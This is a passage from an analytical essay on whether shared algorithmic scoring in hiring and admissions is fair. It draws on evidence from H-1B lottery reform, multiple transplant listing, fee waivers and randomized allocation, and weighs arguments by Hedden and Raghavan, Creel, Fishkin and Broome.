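Limits on applications can also make selection less accurate. Peng and Garg's result that separate scores together identify the best applicants almost perfectly depends on many institutions assessing each person, and Britain's limit allows only five. Comparing Britain with the United States would not isolate the limit's effect, because their admissions systems differ in many other ways.

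### Registering at several transplant centers

American patients who need an organ transplant can register at more than one center. Hospitals near the donor usually get the first offers, so registering in another part of the country gives a patient access to more donors. But the second center normally does its own evaluation, which insurance may not cover, and the patient must be able to get there within hours.

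*Outcomes of Multiple Listing for Adult Heart Transplantation in the United States* (2015), by Raymond Givens and colleagues, covers adults on American waiting lists for a heart between 2000 and 2013. Only 2% had registered at more than one center, and they tended to live in richer areas. About 74% of them received a heart, compared with 70% of other patients, and 8% died waiting, compared with 12%. Differences in health may explain part of these gaps.

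A shared score does not remove this kind of advantage. Since 2002 a national formula has ranked most liver patients by medical urgency, but the score needed to get a liver has varied by region because supply and demand vary. Patients who can travel can register where the cutoff is lower. Limiting everyone to one center would stop this, but it would also prevent patients whose local center has few organs from seeking one elsewhere. Offering organs over wider areas makes the cutoffs more equal, but organs then spend longer in transit.

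### Counting each person once

The H-1B visa lets American employers temporarily hire foreign workers for jobs that normally require a degree. Congress limits most new H-1B visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Demand is much higher, so the government holds a lottery among the people employers register.

Until 2024, each registration was a separate entry, so a person registered by five employers had five chances. If a quarter of registrations won, someone with one registration had a 25% chance of winning, and someone with five had about 76%. The number of people with at least five registrations rose from 700 to 9,155 in two years, according to official figures reported by the National Law Review, and one person had more than 83.

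The Department of Homeland Security's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) says that the large number of multiple registrations had raised concerns that some employers were working together to improve a worker's odds. The rule enters each person in the lottery once, however many employers register them, and uses passports or other travel documents to identify duplicates. If a person wins, every employer that registered them can apply for the visa, so someone with several genuine job offers can still choose between them.

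The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gives the figures for the last lottery under the old rule and the first under the new one.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible registrations | 758,994 | 470,342 |
| People with an eligible registration | 450,354 | 443,108 |
| Registrations per person | 1.69 | 1.06 |

The number of people fell by less than 2%, while the number of extra registrations (those beyond each person's first) fell by 91%, from about 309,000 to 27,000. The registration fee was $10 in both years, so it cannot explain the drop. The passport requirement and fear of fraud investigations may have contributed, but the timing strongly suggests that most of the extra registrations were filed only to improve the odds.

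The visa selection is a lottery, so this change tests only the effect of multiple entries. It provides no evidence about coaching, the accuracy of a shared score or how employers judge people. People with many registrations needed employers willing to register them, but the figures do not show whether they were also richer.

The new rule resembles a single lottery number in school choice, because one draw now counts for every employer that registers a person. Employers share only the draw and still choose whom to register by their own methods, so the reform removed the advantage of multiple entries without requiring them to agree on who is suitable.

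The government has since given some people extra entries again. Its 2025 proposal would enter each person between one and four times, depending on how their pay compares with wages for the same occupation in the same area. To prevent gaming, the proposal would require an employer that lists several work locations to use the one with the lowest wage level. The Department of Homeland Security adopted weighted selection in December 2025, in a final rule with the same title as the proposal. USCIS, which runs the lottery, describes the new process in *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4* as giving priority to higher-skilled and higher-paid workers.

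### Making applications cheaper

Colleges can make it easier for more people to apply widely, instead of limiting those who already do. Even small costs can matter. *Small Differences That Matter* (Pallais, 2015) studies a change in 1997, when the company behind the ACT began letting students send four free score reports instead of three. Each additional report cost $6. After the change, students sent more reports and applied to a wider range of colleges, and low-income students attended more selective ones.

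Caroline Hoxby and Sarah Turner tested a broader form of help in *Expanding College Opportunities for High-Achieving, Low-Income Students* (2013). They mailed students information about colleges and fee waivers that required no paperwork. This cost about $6 per student. The students applied to more colleges, got into more and enrolled at more selective ones. A later College Board campaign used similar ideas with hundreds of thousands of students, but Oded Gurantz and colleagues (2021) found almost no change in where those students enrolled. Cheap help can work, but its effects may be hard to repeat on a large scale.

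A common form makes applying easier for everyone, including people who already apply widely. Suppose all applicants are equally suitable, institutions' errors are independent, and there are places for half of the applicants. Half can submit one application each and the other half can submit five. Suppose also that a common form doubles these numbers to two and ten.

| Applications sent by each half | Chance for those who send fewer | Chance for those who send more |
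|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| 2 and 10 | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| 5 and 10 | 38.2% | 61.8% |

Doubling everyone's applications doesn't change anyone's chance of a place. The chance that any one application succeeds falls from 24.5% to about 13%, which exactly cancels the benefit of sending more. Under these assumptions, the gap depends only on the ratio between the two groups' applications. In the last row, fee waivers then help the first group send five applications each while the other group still sends ten, and the gap falls from 51 points to 24.

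Fee waivers can reduce the advantage of applicants who can afford to apply to more colleges, because only people with low incomes receive them. They may already have removed much of this advantage in the United States, where many of the Common App applicants who apply to the most colleges have a waiver. But waivers do not reduce the time it takes to write extra essays, and colleges lose revenue while receiving more applications to read.

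In *Reducing Frictions in College Admissions*, Brian Knight and Nathan Schiff (2022) studied colleges that joined the Common App. After joining, colleges received more applications, enrolled a smaller share of the students they admitted, and attracted more students from other states and countries. Knight and Schiff also found some evidence that new students' SAT scores rose. Since the member colleges were already relatively selective, this may have widened the gap between them and other colleges. Brazil's admissions platform had similar effects on students' scores and how far away they came from, although it also introduced a shared exam. Making it easier to apply can therefore increase competition from well-prepared students elsewhere, whether or not colleges share a score.

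### A lottery near the cutoff

An ordinary cutoff lets a small difference in scores decide who is selected, even when the scores are not accurate enough to justify it. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes several kinds of lottery instead. The paper's main reasons are moral, but the lotteries would also change who benefits from a few extra points.

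Suppose 1,000 people apply for 250 places. With an ordinary cutoff, the top 250 get in. In one version of the proposal, the top 125 get in automatically and the next 250 enter a lottery for the other 125 places, with slightly better odds for those with higher scores. The people ranked 250th and 251st each have roughly a 50% chance, whereas the ordinary cutoff would admit the first and reject the second.

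Jain and colleagues tested this version on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, treating places on assistance programs as the scarce resource. A place counted as well used if it went to someone who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When places went to the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% were well used, and the lottery reduced this by only 0.8%.

A different lottery can reduce accuracy even less. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. People selected by all 11 versions got a place. People selected by only some entered a lottery, and their odds rose with the number of versions that had selected them. With one type of model, this reduced accuracy from 64.3% to 64.1%, while a lottery near the cutoff that randomized equally often reduced it to 63.7%. The versions disagree about people whose predictions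 are uncertain, and not all of those people are near the cutoff.

A lottery near the cutoff can leave most of the value of coaching in place. It replaces one threshold with two, one for entering the lottery and a higher one for admission without it. In the example, if everyone in the lottery has equal odds, passing either threshold raises an applicant's chance of admission by 50 percentage points. If scores are normally distributed and the thresholds stay fixed, a small score gain from coaching raises the average applicant's chance by about 8% less than it would with a single cutoff. A wider lottery could reduce the benefit further, but it would admit more people with low scores.

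The lottery can also increase the advantage of applying widely. If ten colleges share a score but each holds its own lottery, someone in the middle range who applies to all ten gets ten draws. A single lottery number that counts at every college would prevent this, but people with bad numbers would then be rejected everywhere.

Jain and colleagues want separate draws in order to reduce systemic rejection. In one of their simulations, a lottery lowered expected accuracy by about 2% but reduced systemic rejection by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. But in these simulations, one person could win several places. In a market with a fixed number of places, separate draws change only who misses out, and they favor people who can enter more lotteries.

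### Training models to make different mistakes

Software developers can also try to reduce systemic rejection by making employers' models less alike. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to train several accurate models from one dataset so that they don't all fail on the same people. One method is to divide the data into separate parts and train a model on each.

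If three models trained this way each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular suitable applicant, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject this person is 0.8%. An equally suitable person who applies to only one of the three employers still has a 20% chance of rejection. If the employers shared one model with the same error rate, both people would have a 20% chance of being rejected everywhere they applied. The method therefore protects people who can apply widely and restores their advantage over people who cannot. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold do not examine differences in applicants' resources or in how many applications they send.

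Separate models don't help when the data lack the information needed to recognize someone as suitable. Suppose one in every 1,000 people has a particular unusual but good background. A random sample of 1,000 records has about a 37% chance of including nobody with that background, and every model trained on the sample may then reject people who have it. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold prove that only more data can make shared failures rare in cases like this.

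Dividing the data also gives each model less to learn from. However, an earlier result implies that two models trained on separate halves can both misjudge the same applicant less often, on average, than the known guaranteed maximum error rate for one model trained on all the data. The result applies only when at least one rule the models could learn would classify everyone correctly, which is unlikely in hiring.

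### Averaging everyone's evaluations

Institutions could instead share one combined score, such as the average discussed earlier as a defense against gaming. This score would draw on more information than a single ordinary tool does.

Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 1,000 candidates whose suitability was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each evaluation equaled a candidate's suitability plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared ordinary monoculture and polyculture with a third system, in which all firms used the average of the evaluations they would have made separately.

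Hedden and Raghavan ran each system in two kinds of market. In one, firms took turns in random order and each hired its top remaining candidate. In the other, each firm had ten jobs, candidates had random preferences, and deferred acceptance matched the two sides. They measured performance by the average suitability of the people hired, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible group to 1 for the best.

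The combined score performed best in both markets for every number of firms tested. Polyculture was a close second, and ordinary monoculture did worse. Under polyculture, the firms collectively have the same information as the combined score, but each hiring decision uses only part of it.

Averaging the evaluations of ten firms reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to about 0.16 and raises the correlation between the score and true suitability from 0.89 to 0.99. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the evaluations share, so if half of the error variance is common to every firm, the correlation reaches only about 0.94.

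The simulation compares how well firms choose but doesn't examine how resources affect applicants. In Peng and Garg's model, however, extra applications do not help under any shared score, including a combined one. By sharing a combined score, firms could therefore remove the advantage of applying widely without giving up the accuracy of separate judgments. But like any more accurate score, a combined one could widen the overall gap.

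Averaging the firms' evaluations into a combined score works only if every firm evaluates every candidate, including those who want to apply to only one firm. Otherwise, a strong candidate who applies to ten firms gets an accurate average, while an equally strong one who applies to one firm depends on a single evaluation. With 1,000 candidates and ten firms, that requires 10,000 evaluations, compared with 3,000 if each candidate applied to three firms and the firms judged them separately.

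Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build such a score. If the separate evaluations came from hiring managers, the designer would have to ask every manager about every candidate, and avoiding that work may have been the reason for using an algorithm. They also argue that competition should limit the harm from an inaccurate monoculture, because a firm can gain by finding good candidates whom its rivals' shared tool has missed. But a firm that can identify such candidates has little reason to contribute that information to an average its rivals also use. If many firms keep their information private, applicants will again face separate scores, and people who can apply widely will regain their extra chances.

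## The fairness argument, premise by premise

Hedden and Raghavan make their suggestion about unfair advantages in passing and never set it out as an argument. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Fragmented screening rewards people who apply widely and know how the system works.
2. The ability to do these things depends on resources.
3. Advantages gained in this way are unfair.
4. Shared scoring removes them.
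5. Shared scoring does not create equal or greater unfairness of its own.

If all five premises are true, fairness gives institutions a reason to share a score. The first four alone support a weaker conclusion, because removing an unfairness counts in favor of a change even if the change also does some harm. The fifth adds that shared scoring is fairer on balance.

### How much a fragmented system rewards applying widely

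Peng and Garg's theorem supports the first premise, provided that institutions do not all make the same mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that separate judgments are independent. They note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate people with non-native accents, and that algorithms often learn from overlapping data.

They raise this point to defend monoculture, because a market loses less accuracy by moving to a single score if separate judgments already share their errors. But shared errors also mean that well-resourced applicants have less of an advantage for a single score to remove, so a defender of monoculture cannot make both the accuracy argument and the fairness argument at full strength.

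Still, in the earlier example where all employers shared half of the error variance, people who applied ten times kept a lead of about 45 points. The premise fails only if separate judgments agree almost completely.

### Who can afford to try again

Well-resourced applicants seem to have an obvious advantage in applying widely when it takes money, but a less obvious one when it takes time. Hedden and Raghavan cite the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, who argue that wealthier and better-educated people are generally better at learning and exploiting the rules of a scoring system, but that disadvantaged people sometimes have more time or motivation to do so.

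In the earlier example, the half of the applicants who sent ten applications had about a 62% chance of a place, and the half who sent five had about a 38% chance. Suppose the first half are out of work and the second half have jobs. A shared score would give everyone a 50% chance. If the unemployed applicants are also poorer, the shared score takes away an advantage that poorer people had. That advantage might even have been fair, since Hedden and Raghavan accept that worse-off people can have a stronger claim to a job because they need it more.

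An unemployed applicant has time to fill in more forms, but that time cannot replace money for application fees or a parent who knows which firms are hiring. Bambauer and Zarsky also expect people to call it cheating when someone of low status exploits a rule, and shrewdness when someone of high status does. If employers react in the same way, the same tactic may be riskier for a poor applicant than for a rich one.

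The premise therefore holds in some markets but not others. It is most plausible where applying takes money or inside knowledge, and least plausible where applying takes only time or where fee waivers cover the cost. Fee waivers cover the cost for nearly half of the Common App users who apply to the most colleges.

### What makes an advantage unfair

Philosophers disagree about what equality of opportunity requires, and so about which advantages are unfair. In *Equality of Opportunity*, Elford orders the competing views by how many obstacles to success they rule out. On the least demanding formal view, opportunities are equal if no law or threat keeps anyone from competing. More demanding formal views also require institutions to publicize positions and forbid nepotism, racial discrimination and technical hurdles meant to exclude particular people, such as the literacy tests that once kept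 Black Americans from voting.

A meritocratic view adds that the best-qualified applicant should get the place. Some writers treat this as part of formal equality, under the slogan "careers open to talents". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *Equality of Opportunity* describes a hypothetical communist society in which all privileges go to party members and an exam decides who can join. If the top scorer is the person best qualified for membership and gets the place, the society satisfies formal equality of opportunity. This view therefore gives no reason to object to a single test as such, even one that controls access to everything worth having.

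John Rawls thought fairness required more. He wrote that "all should have a fair chance to attain" social positions (quoted in Bruenig, *Liberal equality of opportunity according to Rawls*). He meant that people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The gap at equal suitability measures something different, because suitability at eighteen already reflects years of schooling. If talent and willingness are spread evenly across social classes, his principle implies that the overall gap should be zero.

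These views give different verdicts on three things that families pay for.

| What the family pays for | Formal view | Meritocratic view | Rawls's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| An application fee | Fair, unless the fee is meant to exclude | Unfair if it changes who gets the place | Unfair if some cannot pay |
| A tutor who teaches a real skill | Fair | Fair | Unfair if some cannot pay |
| A tutor who teaches only the test | Fair | Unfair if it changes who gets the place | Unfair if some cannot pay |

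A fee can change who gets the place, either by keeping the best-qualified person from applying or by letting a weaker applicant pay for ten attempts and get lucky in one. The fee violates Rawls's principle more directly, because it gives two equally talented and willing people different prospects when only one of them can pay.

Rawls and the meritocrats disagree about tutoring that teaches a real skill. A student who has learned to write clearly is better qualified, so a meritocrat thinks the college should choose that student. On Rawls's view, it is unfair if an equally talented and willing student could not afford the same lessons, even though the admissions officer may have done nothing wrong. Elford distinguishes between equality of opportunity as a rule for selectors and as an ideal for society as a whole. Some philosophers connect the two by holding that a university should choose the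 best qualified applicants only if everyone has had an equal opportunity to become qualified.

Applying widely is most like paying the fee or hiring the tutor who teaches only the test, because it improves an applicant's chances without making them more suitable. If the ability to apply widely depends on an applicant's resources, the practice is unfair on both the meritocratic view and Rawls's.

One objection is that people who send many applications have earned better odds by their effort, much as spectators in König and colleagues' experiment thought that skillful players deserved more. Rawls's principle leaves room for this because it compares people who are equally willing to try. Suppose two applicants each spend ten hours on their search. One completes six good applications because a parent explained the system, and the other completes two. Effort does not explain this difference, though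 it might if the second applicant had chosen to spend only three hours.

### Which of these advantages a shared score removes

When institutions share one score and a common cutoff, paying for a second application does not improve an applicant's chances, but someone who cannot pay even one fee is still shut out. Lessons in a real skill keep their value, and lessons in taking the test may become more valuable. A meritocrat could therefore find that a shared score removes the unfair advantage of paying for more applications but increases the unfair advantage of test coaching.

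Hedden and Raghavan recognize this. They write that a move to monoculture does not so much reduce people's agency as "redistribute its returns", and they claim only that it can reduce unfair advantages. That claim is weaker than the fourth premise, but it still gives fairness some weight as a reason to share a score.

The premise also depends on a shared algorithm giving each person a single score. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a hiring platform can score the same person differently for different firms, depending on how well the person fits each one. They also suggest that randomization or personalization could restore some benefits of polyculture. But whenever one algorithm gives the same person different answers at different firms, each further application gives that person another chance, and people who can apply widely regain part of their advantage. The strictest monoculture, which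 worries critics most, does the most to remove that advantage.

### Arbitrary exclusion at scale

Creel and Hellman think the moral problem arises when a whole sector follows the same arbitrary rule, and that an arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is choosing badly, but applicants have no right to an employer who pursues its own interests well. Suppose instead that a model's training data includes a few graduates of one small college, all of whom happened to be poor employees. The model may then mark down everyone from that college. If every employer in a field uses it, a capable graduate loses access to the entire field for a reason that does not help the employers.

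Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even an accurate rule may lack a good enough one, since its accuracy shows only that it serves the employers. The person excluded need not belong to a disadvantaged group. In a talk at MIT, announced in MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel asked whether it is unfair for a system's quirks to keep excluding a small number of people, and whether the unfairness depends on a link to bias. Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel argues in an unpublished manuscript that discrimination cannot account for all the harm.

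Their main reply is that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people end up without one whether firms share a ranking or use separate ones. A firm that finds its first choice already hired moves on to the next person, so a rejection by one firm does not mean a rejection by all. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, and all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate has a one-third chance of going without a job in both cases: two of the six possible shared rankings, or 12 of the 36 possible combinations of separate rankings.

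This reply works only where the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to loans by assuming that lenders have roughly a fixed amount to lend. If lenders instead lend to everyone who seems likely to repay, and raise more money when they need it, a shared score can increase the number of people that every lender refuses.

A fixed number of jobs also does not determine who should get them. Peng and Garg found that monoculture is more likely than polyculture to exclude people whom perfectly informed firms would have hired. Those people have a complaint even if the total number of people without jobs has not changed.

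#### Creel's contractualist argument

Creel's manuscript, as Hedden and Raghavan describe it, draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which judges principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Creel argues that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject monoculture if a feasible alternative with only minor drawbacks would reduce systemic exclusion instead of shifting it to other people. Creel would prefer that each firm add some randomness to its screening.

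Creel is concerned with access to human consideration, and randomness can increase the number of people who receive it. This is true even when the number of jobs is fixed, so that randomness can only change who goes without one. Suppose 100 people apply to five employers, each of which interviews ten of them and hires one. If the employers share a screen and all interview the same ten people, only those ten get interviews. If each employer instead chooses its ten independently and at random, about 41 people get at least one interview, although five people get jobs in both cases.

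Hedden and Raghavan argue that the people without interviews still had a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can give someone practice or confidence, and that human consideration might be valuable in itself, but they think an interview usually matters little to someone who does not get the job.

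One premise of the fairness argument is that algorithms handle hiring from start to finish. This allows monoculture to be studied in its purest form, on the reasoning that if the extreme version is fairly harmless, milder versions probably are too. But full automation leaves out a main benefit of interviews, which is that a person can notice what the score got wrong. In a market with interviews, a shared screen may keep an applicant from reaching the only stage where a mistake could be corrected.

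Poorer applicants could use Creel's test against separate scores as well. In the earlier market, where half the applicants applied once and half applied ten times, those who applied once had a 16.5% chance of a place, compared with 50% under a shared score. They could reasonably object to separate scores if an easy remedy was available. But the remedy need not be a shared score, since help with applications might also raise their chances.

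#### Groups, and the same people every year

Critics also worry that a single algorithm could shut out an entire social group. Hedden and Raghavan answer that this risk depends on what we know about the algorithms. If we know nothing about them and treat them as random rankings, any given group is as likely to be shut out under polyculture as under monoculture. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm does this, monoculture won't exclude a whole group, but polyculture still could by chance.

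Random rankings are a poor guide to the treatment of disadvantaged applicants. Peng and Garg say their results do not address the concern that monoculture could spread racial or socioeconomic bias, and Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities in some positions that one vendor screened. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that bias may be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm than in the combined effects of many. That is plausible if someone can examine the algorithm, but Bommasani and colleagues were the first researchers to observe how a vendor's algorithms had treated the same applicants at several employers.

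Hedden and Raghavan also deny that monoculture must leave the same people jobless every year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires only its favorite, so B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C are hired again. Under a shared ranking, a change in who comes last always changes who goes without a job.

This reply assumes that the person at the bottom can move up. Hedden and Raghavan expect any good algorithm to consider recent job performance, but someone who had no job last year has no recent performance to show. Jain and colleagues describe how one early rejection can lead to others, which the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson calls patterned inequality. Separate employers can cause the same problem if they all want recent experience, but a shared score leaves no employer that might overlook the gap.

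### A single narrow path

Another objection applies even to a score that makes no mistakes. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) takes it from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In an imaginary society, warriors have all the wealth and esteem, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. The children of warriors usually win because they are better fed and better trained.

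Suppose the society then raises all children in the same academies from birth. Everyone now has an equal start, but a child who is gifted at music and not at fighting still has no route to a good life. Fishkin calls a contest like this a bottleneck, a narrow place that people have to pass through to reach many opportunities. How severe a bottleneck is depends on how many people and opportunities it affects, and on whether failing to get through bars people from those opportunities or only puts them at a disadvantage. Like Fishkin, Jain and colleagues think a severe bottleneck may need loosening even when the test is legitimate.

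A shared score that every employer uses as a minimum requirement is a severe bottleneck. It can also make a privileged childhood more of an advantage, because early training helps more when everything depends on one later test. It may therefore widen the overall gap between well-resourced applicants and others, even as it closes the gap between equally suitable applicants.

The reply about a fixed number of jobs does not fully answer Fishkin. Suppose one employer needs an analyst and another needs someone to deal with customers. Of four applicants, one scores 90 for analysis and 40 for customer work, a second scores 40 and 90, and the other two score 70 on both. If each employer uses its own criterion, the two specialists get the jobs. If both employers rank applicants by the average of the two scores, the all-rounders get the jobs, because they average 70 and the specialists average 65.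 Two people miss out either way, but under the shared score they are the two who would have done the jobs best. Peng and Garg model firms that all want the same people, and they expect monoculture to do worse when firms value different strengths.

Jain and colleagues do not conclude that every shared algorithm is wrong. They distinguish having many algorithms, criteria or decision-makers from pluralism of opportunity, in which people with different characteristics have a variety of chances to reach things they value. Of these, they value only pluralism of opportunity for its own sake. They imagine a wealthy society in which a single decision-maker uses one algorithm that gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. This society still has pluralism of opportunity.

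Their standard can also count against a fragmented system. They write that a variety of models means little if all of them deliver opportunities to the same small group. If separate scores create many routes but only richer applicants can afford to try them, poorer applicants still lack a plurality of opportunities. A pluralist therefore has some reason to welcome a shared score in such a market, but a stronger reason to make the existing routes easier to use.

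### Giving everyone a chance

A shared ranking can fix each person's chance of a place in advance at either zero or one, while separate scores seem to give most people a chance somewhere in between. This difference could matter under John Broome's theory of fairness.

In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to that person, for instance because of need or merit. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, nobody can satisfy both claims, but a lottery gives each patient an equal chance as a substitute. If the claims are unequal, Broome favors a weighted lottery. Jain and colleagues, in their paper on randomized allocation, write the weights as

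chance of person i = c_i / (sum of all c_j)

where c_i is the strength of person i's claim and there is one place to give. Applicants with claims of 3 and 2 would have chances of 60% and 40%. An ordinary cutoff gives the first applicant the place and the second no chance at all, which Broome finds implausible when the second claim is only slightly weaker.

Some philosophers object that nobody could calculate the right weights. Jain and colleagues reply that every way of allocating scarce goods faces a similar difficulty. Sharadin's *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (2016) defends Broome's lotteries against critics.

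Hedden and Raghavan question whether polyculture gives people more of a chance. If every firm's algorithm is deterministic and the firms hire in a known order, separate scores also settle each outcome in advance. They also doubt that fairness requires a lottery when some candidates are more qualified and so have stronger claims. Perhaps, they suggest, fairness requires giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. They say Broome offers no argument for the weighted lottery beyond finding it plausible.

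This reply is strongest when the score can tell whose claim is stronger, and near a cutoff it often cannot.

#### The second-best point

Hedden and Raghavan add that monoculture could be fairer even if Broome is right. Suppose the fair chances for two people are 90% and 10%. A system that gives them 100% and 0% is closer to this ideal than one that gives them 50% each, even though the second system, like the ideal, gives both people a chance. Sharing one feature with the ideal does not make a system better than others that lack it. For example, a perfectly just society might have no soup kitchens, but closing them in an unjust society would not make it more just.

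How far this helps monoculture depends on how unequal the claims are.

| Fair chances | Distance if the stronger claim always wins | Distance if both have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 10 points | 40 points |
| 75% and 25% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 60% and 40% | 40 points | 10 points |

Always choosing the stronger claimant is closer to the ideal only if that person's claim is more than three times as strong. If separate scores favor the stronger claimant to some degree, as they usually would, the ratio must be even higher. And if the shared score picks the wrong person in the first row, the result is 90 points from the ideal. The second-best point therefore supports monoculture most when applicants differ greatly in suitability and least when they are near the cutoff.

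The argument about advantage faces the same objection. Removing the reward for being able to apply widely does not necessarily make an unfair system fairer, even though a perfectly fair system would not have that reward. In Japan, the old limit of one application treated equally strong applicants unequally, yet ending it moved places toward the richer region around Tokyo. Judged by the overall gap, the limit had been offsetting another unfairness.

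Broome's theory also gives some support to shared scoring. Its core principle is to treat equal claims equally, and separate scores violate this when one of two equally suitable people can afford more applications than the other. A shared score gives both the same odds if its errors count as a kind of lottery. But the errors are not a lottery if the algorithm always marks down graduates of one college. Those graduates may seem to have the same chance as everyone else before anyone knows what the algorithm rewards, yet they have none once employers start using it.

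Fairness in Broome's sense is only one consideration. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that withholding a good from everyone with an equal claim to it would be perfectly fair, because everyone would get the same. But a doctor with one kidney to transplant and two patients who need it should still save one of them. Likewise, equal treatment alone would not justify choosing surgeons by pure chance.

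### Three conclusions

The argument could support a reply to one objection to monoculture, a reason in favor of it, or a case for it all things considered.

The fairness argument succeeds as an answer to the objection that monoculture leaves people too little room to improve their prospects, which is how Hedden and Raghavan use it. They need to show only that some of the lost room was an unfair advantage for people with resources. The first four premises establish this for at least some markets, if we weaken "removes" to "reduces".

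The fairness argument also gives a reason for monoculture, but only if three conditions hold. Richer applicants must be the ones who can apply more widely or choose better, the shared score must apply to rich and poor alike, and paid coaching must not raise scores so easily that it replaces the old advantage. Even then, removing this unfairness is no reason to prefer a shared score over fee waivers or other remedies that would remove it at a lower cost.

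The fifth premise is plausible where the number of places is fixed, the score is accurate and responds to things people can change, and applicants have other routes to a good life. It is doubtful where any of these conditions fails. The argument is also not an overall case for monoculture, which would have to weigh matters other than fairness. These include what Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection, that monoculture may produce too little information about people it has underrated. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a platform may stop showing it and never collect evidence that it rated the person too low.

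They tested this in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Firms that began with the same information hired worse candidates than firms that began with separate information, and their choices revealed less about who the best candidates were. A shared system that pooled all the firms' initial information hired better candidates than either and revealed about as much as separate firms did. They doubt that anyone would build such a system. They write that monoculture "may not be such a bad thing after all", which is much weaker than a recommendation to adopt it.
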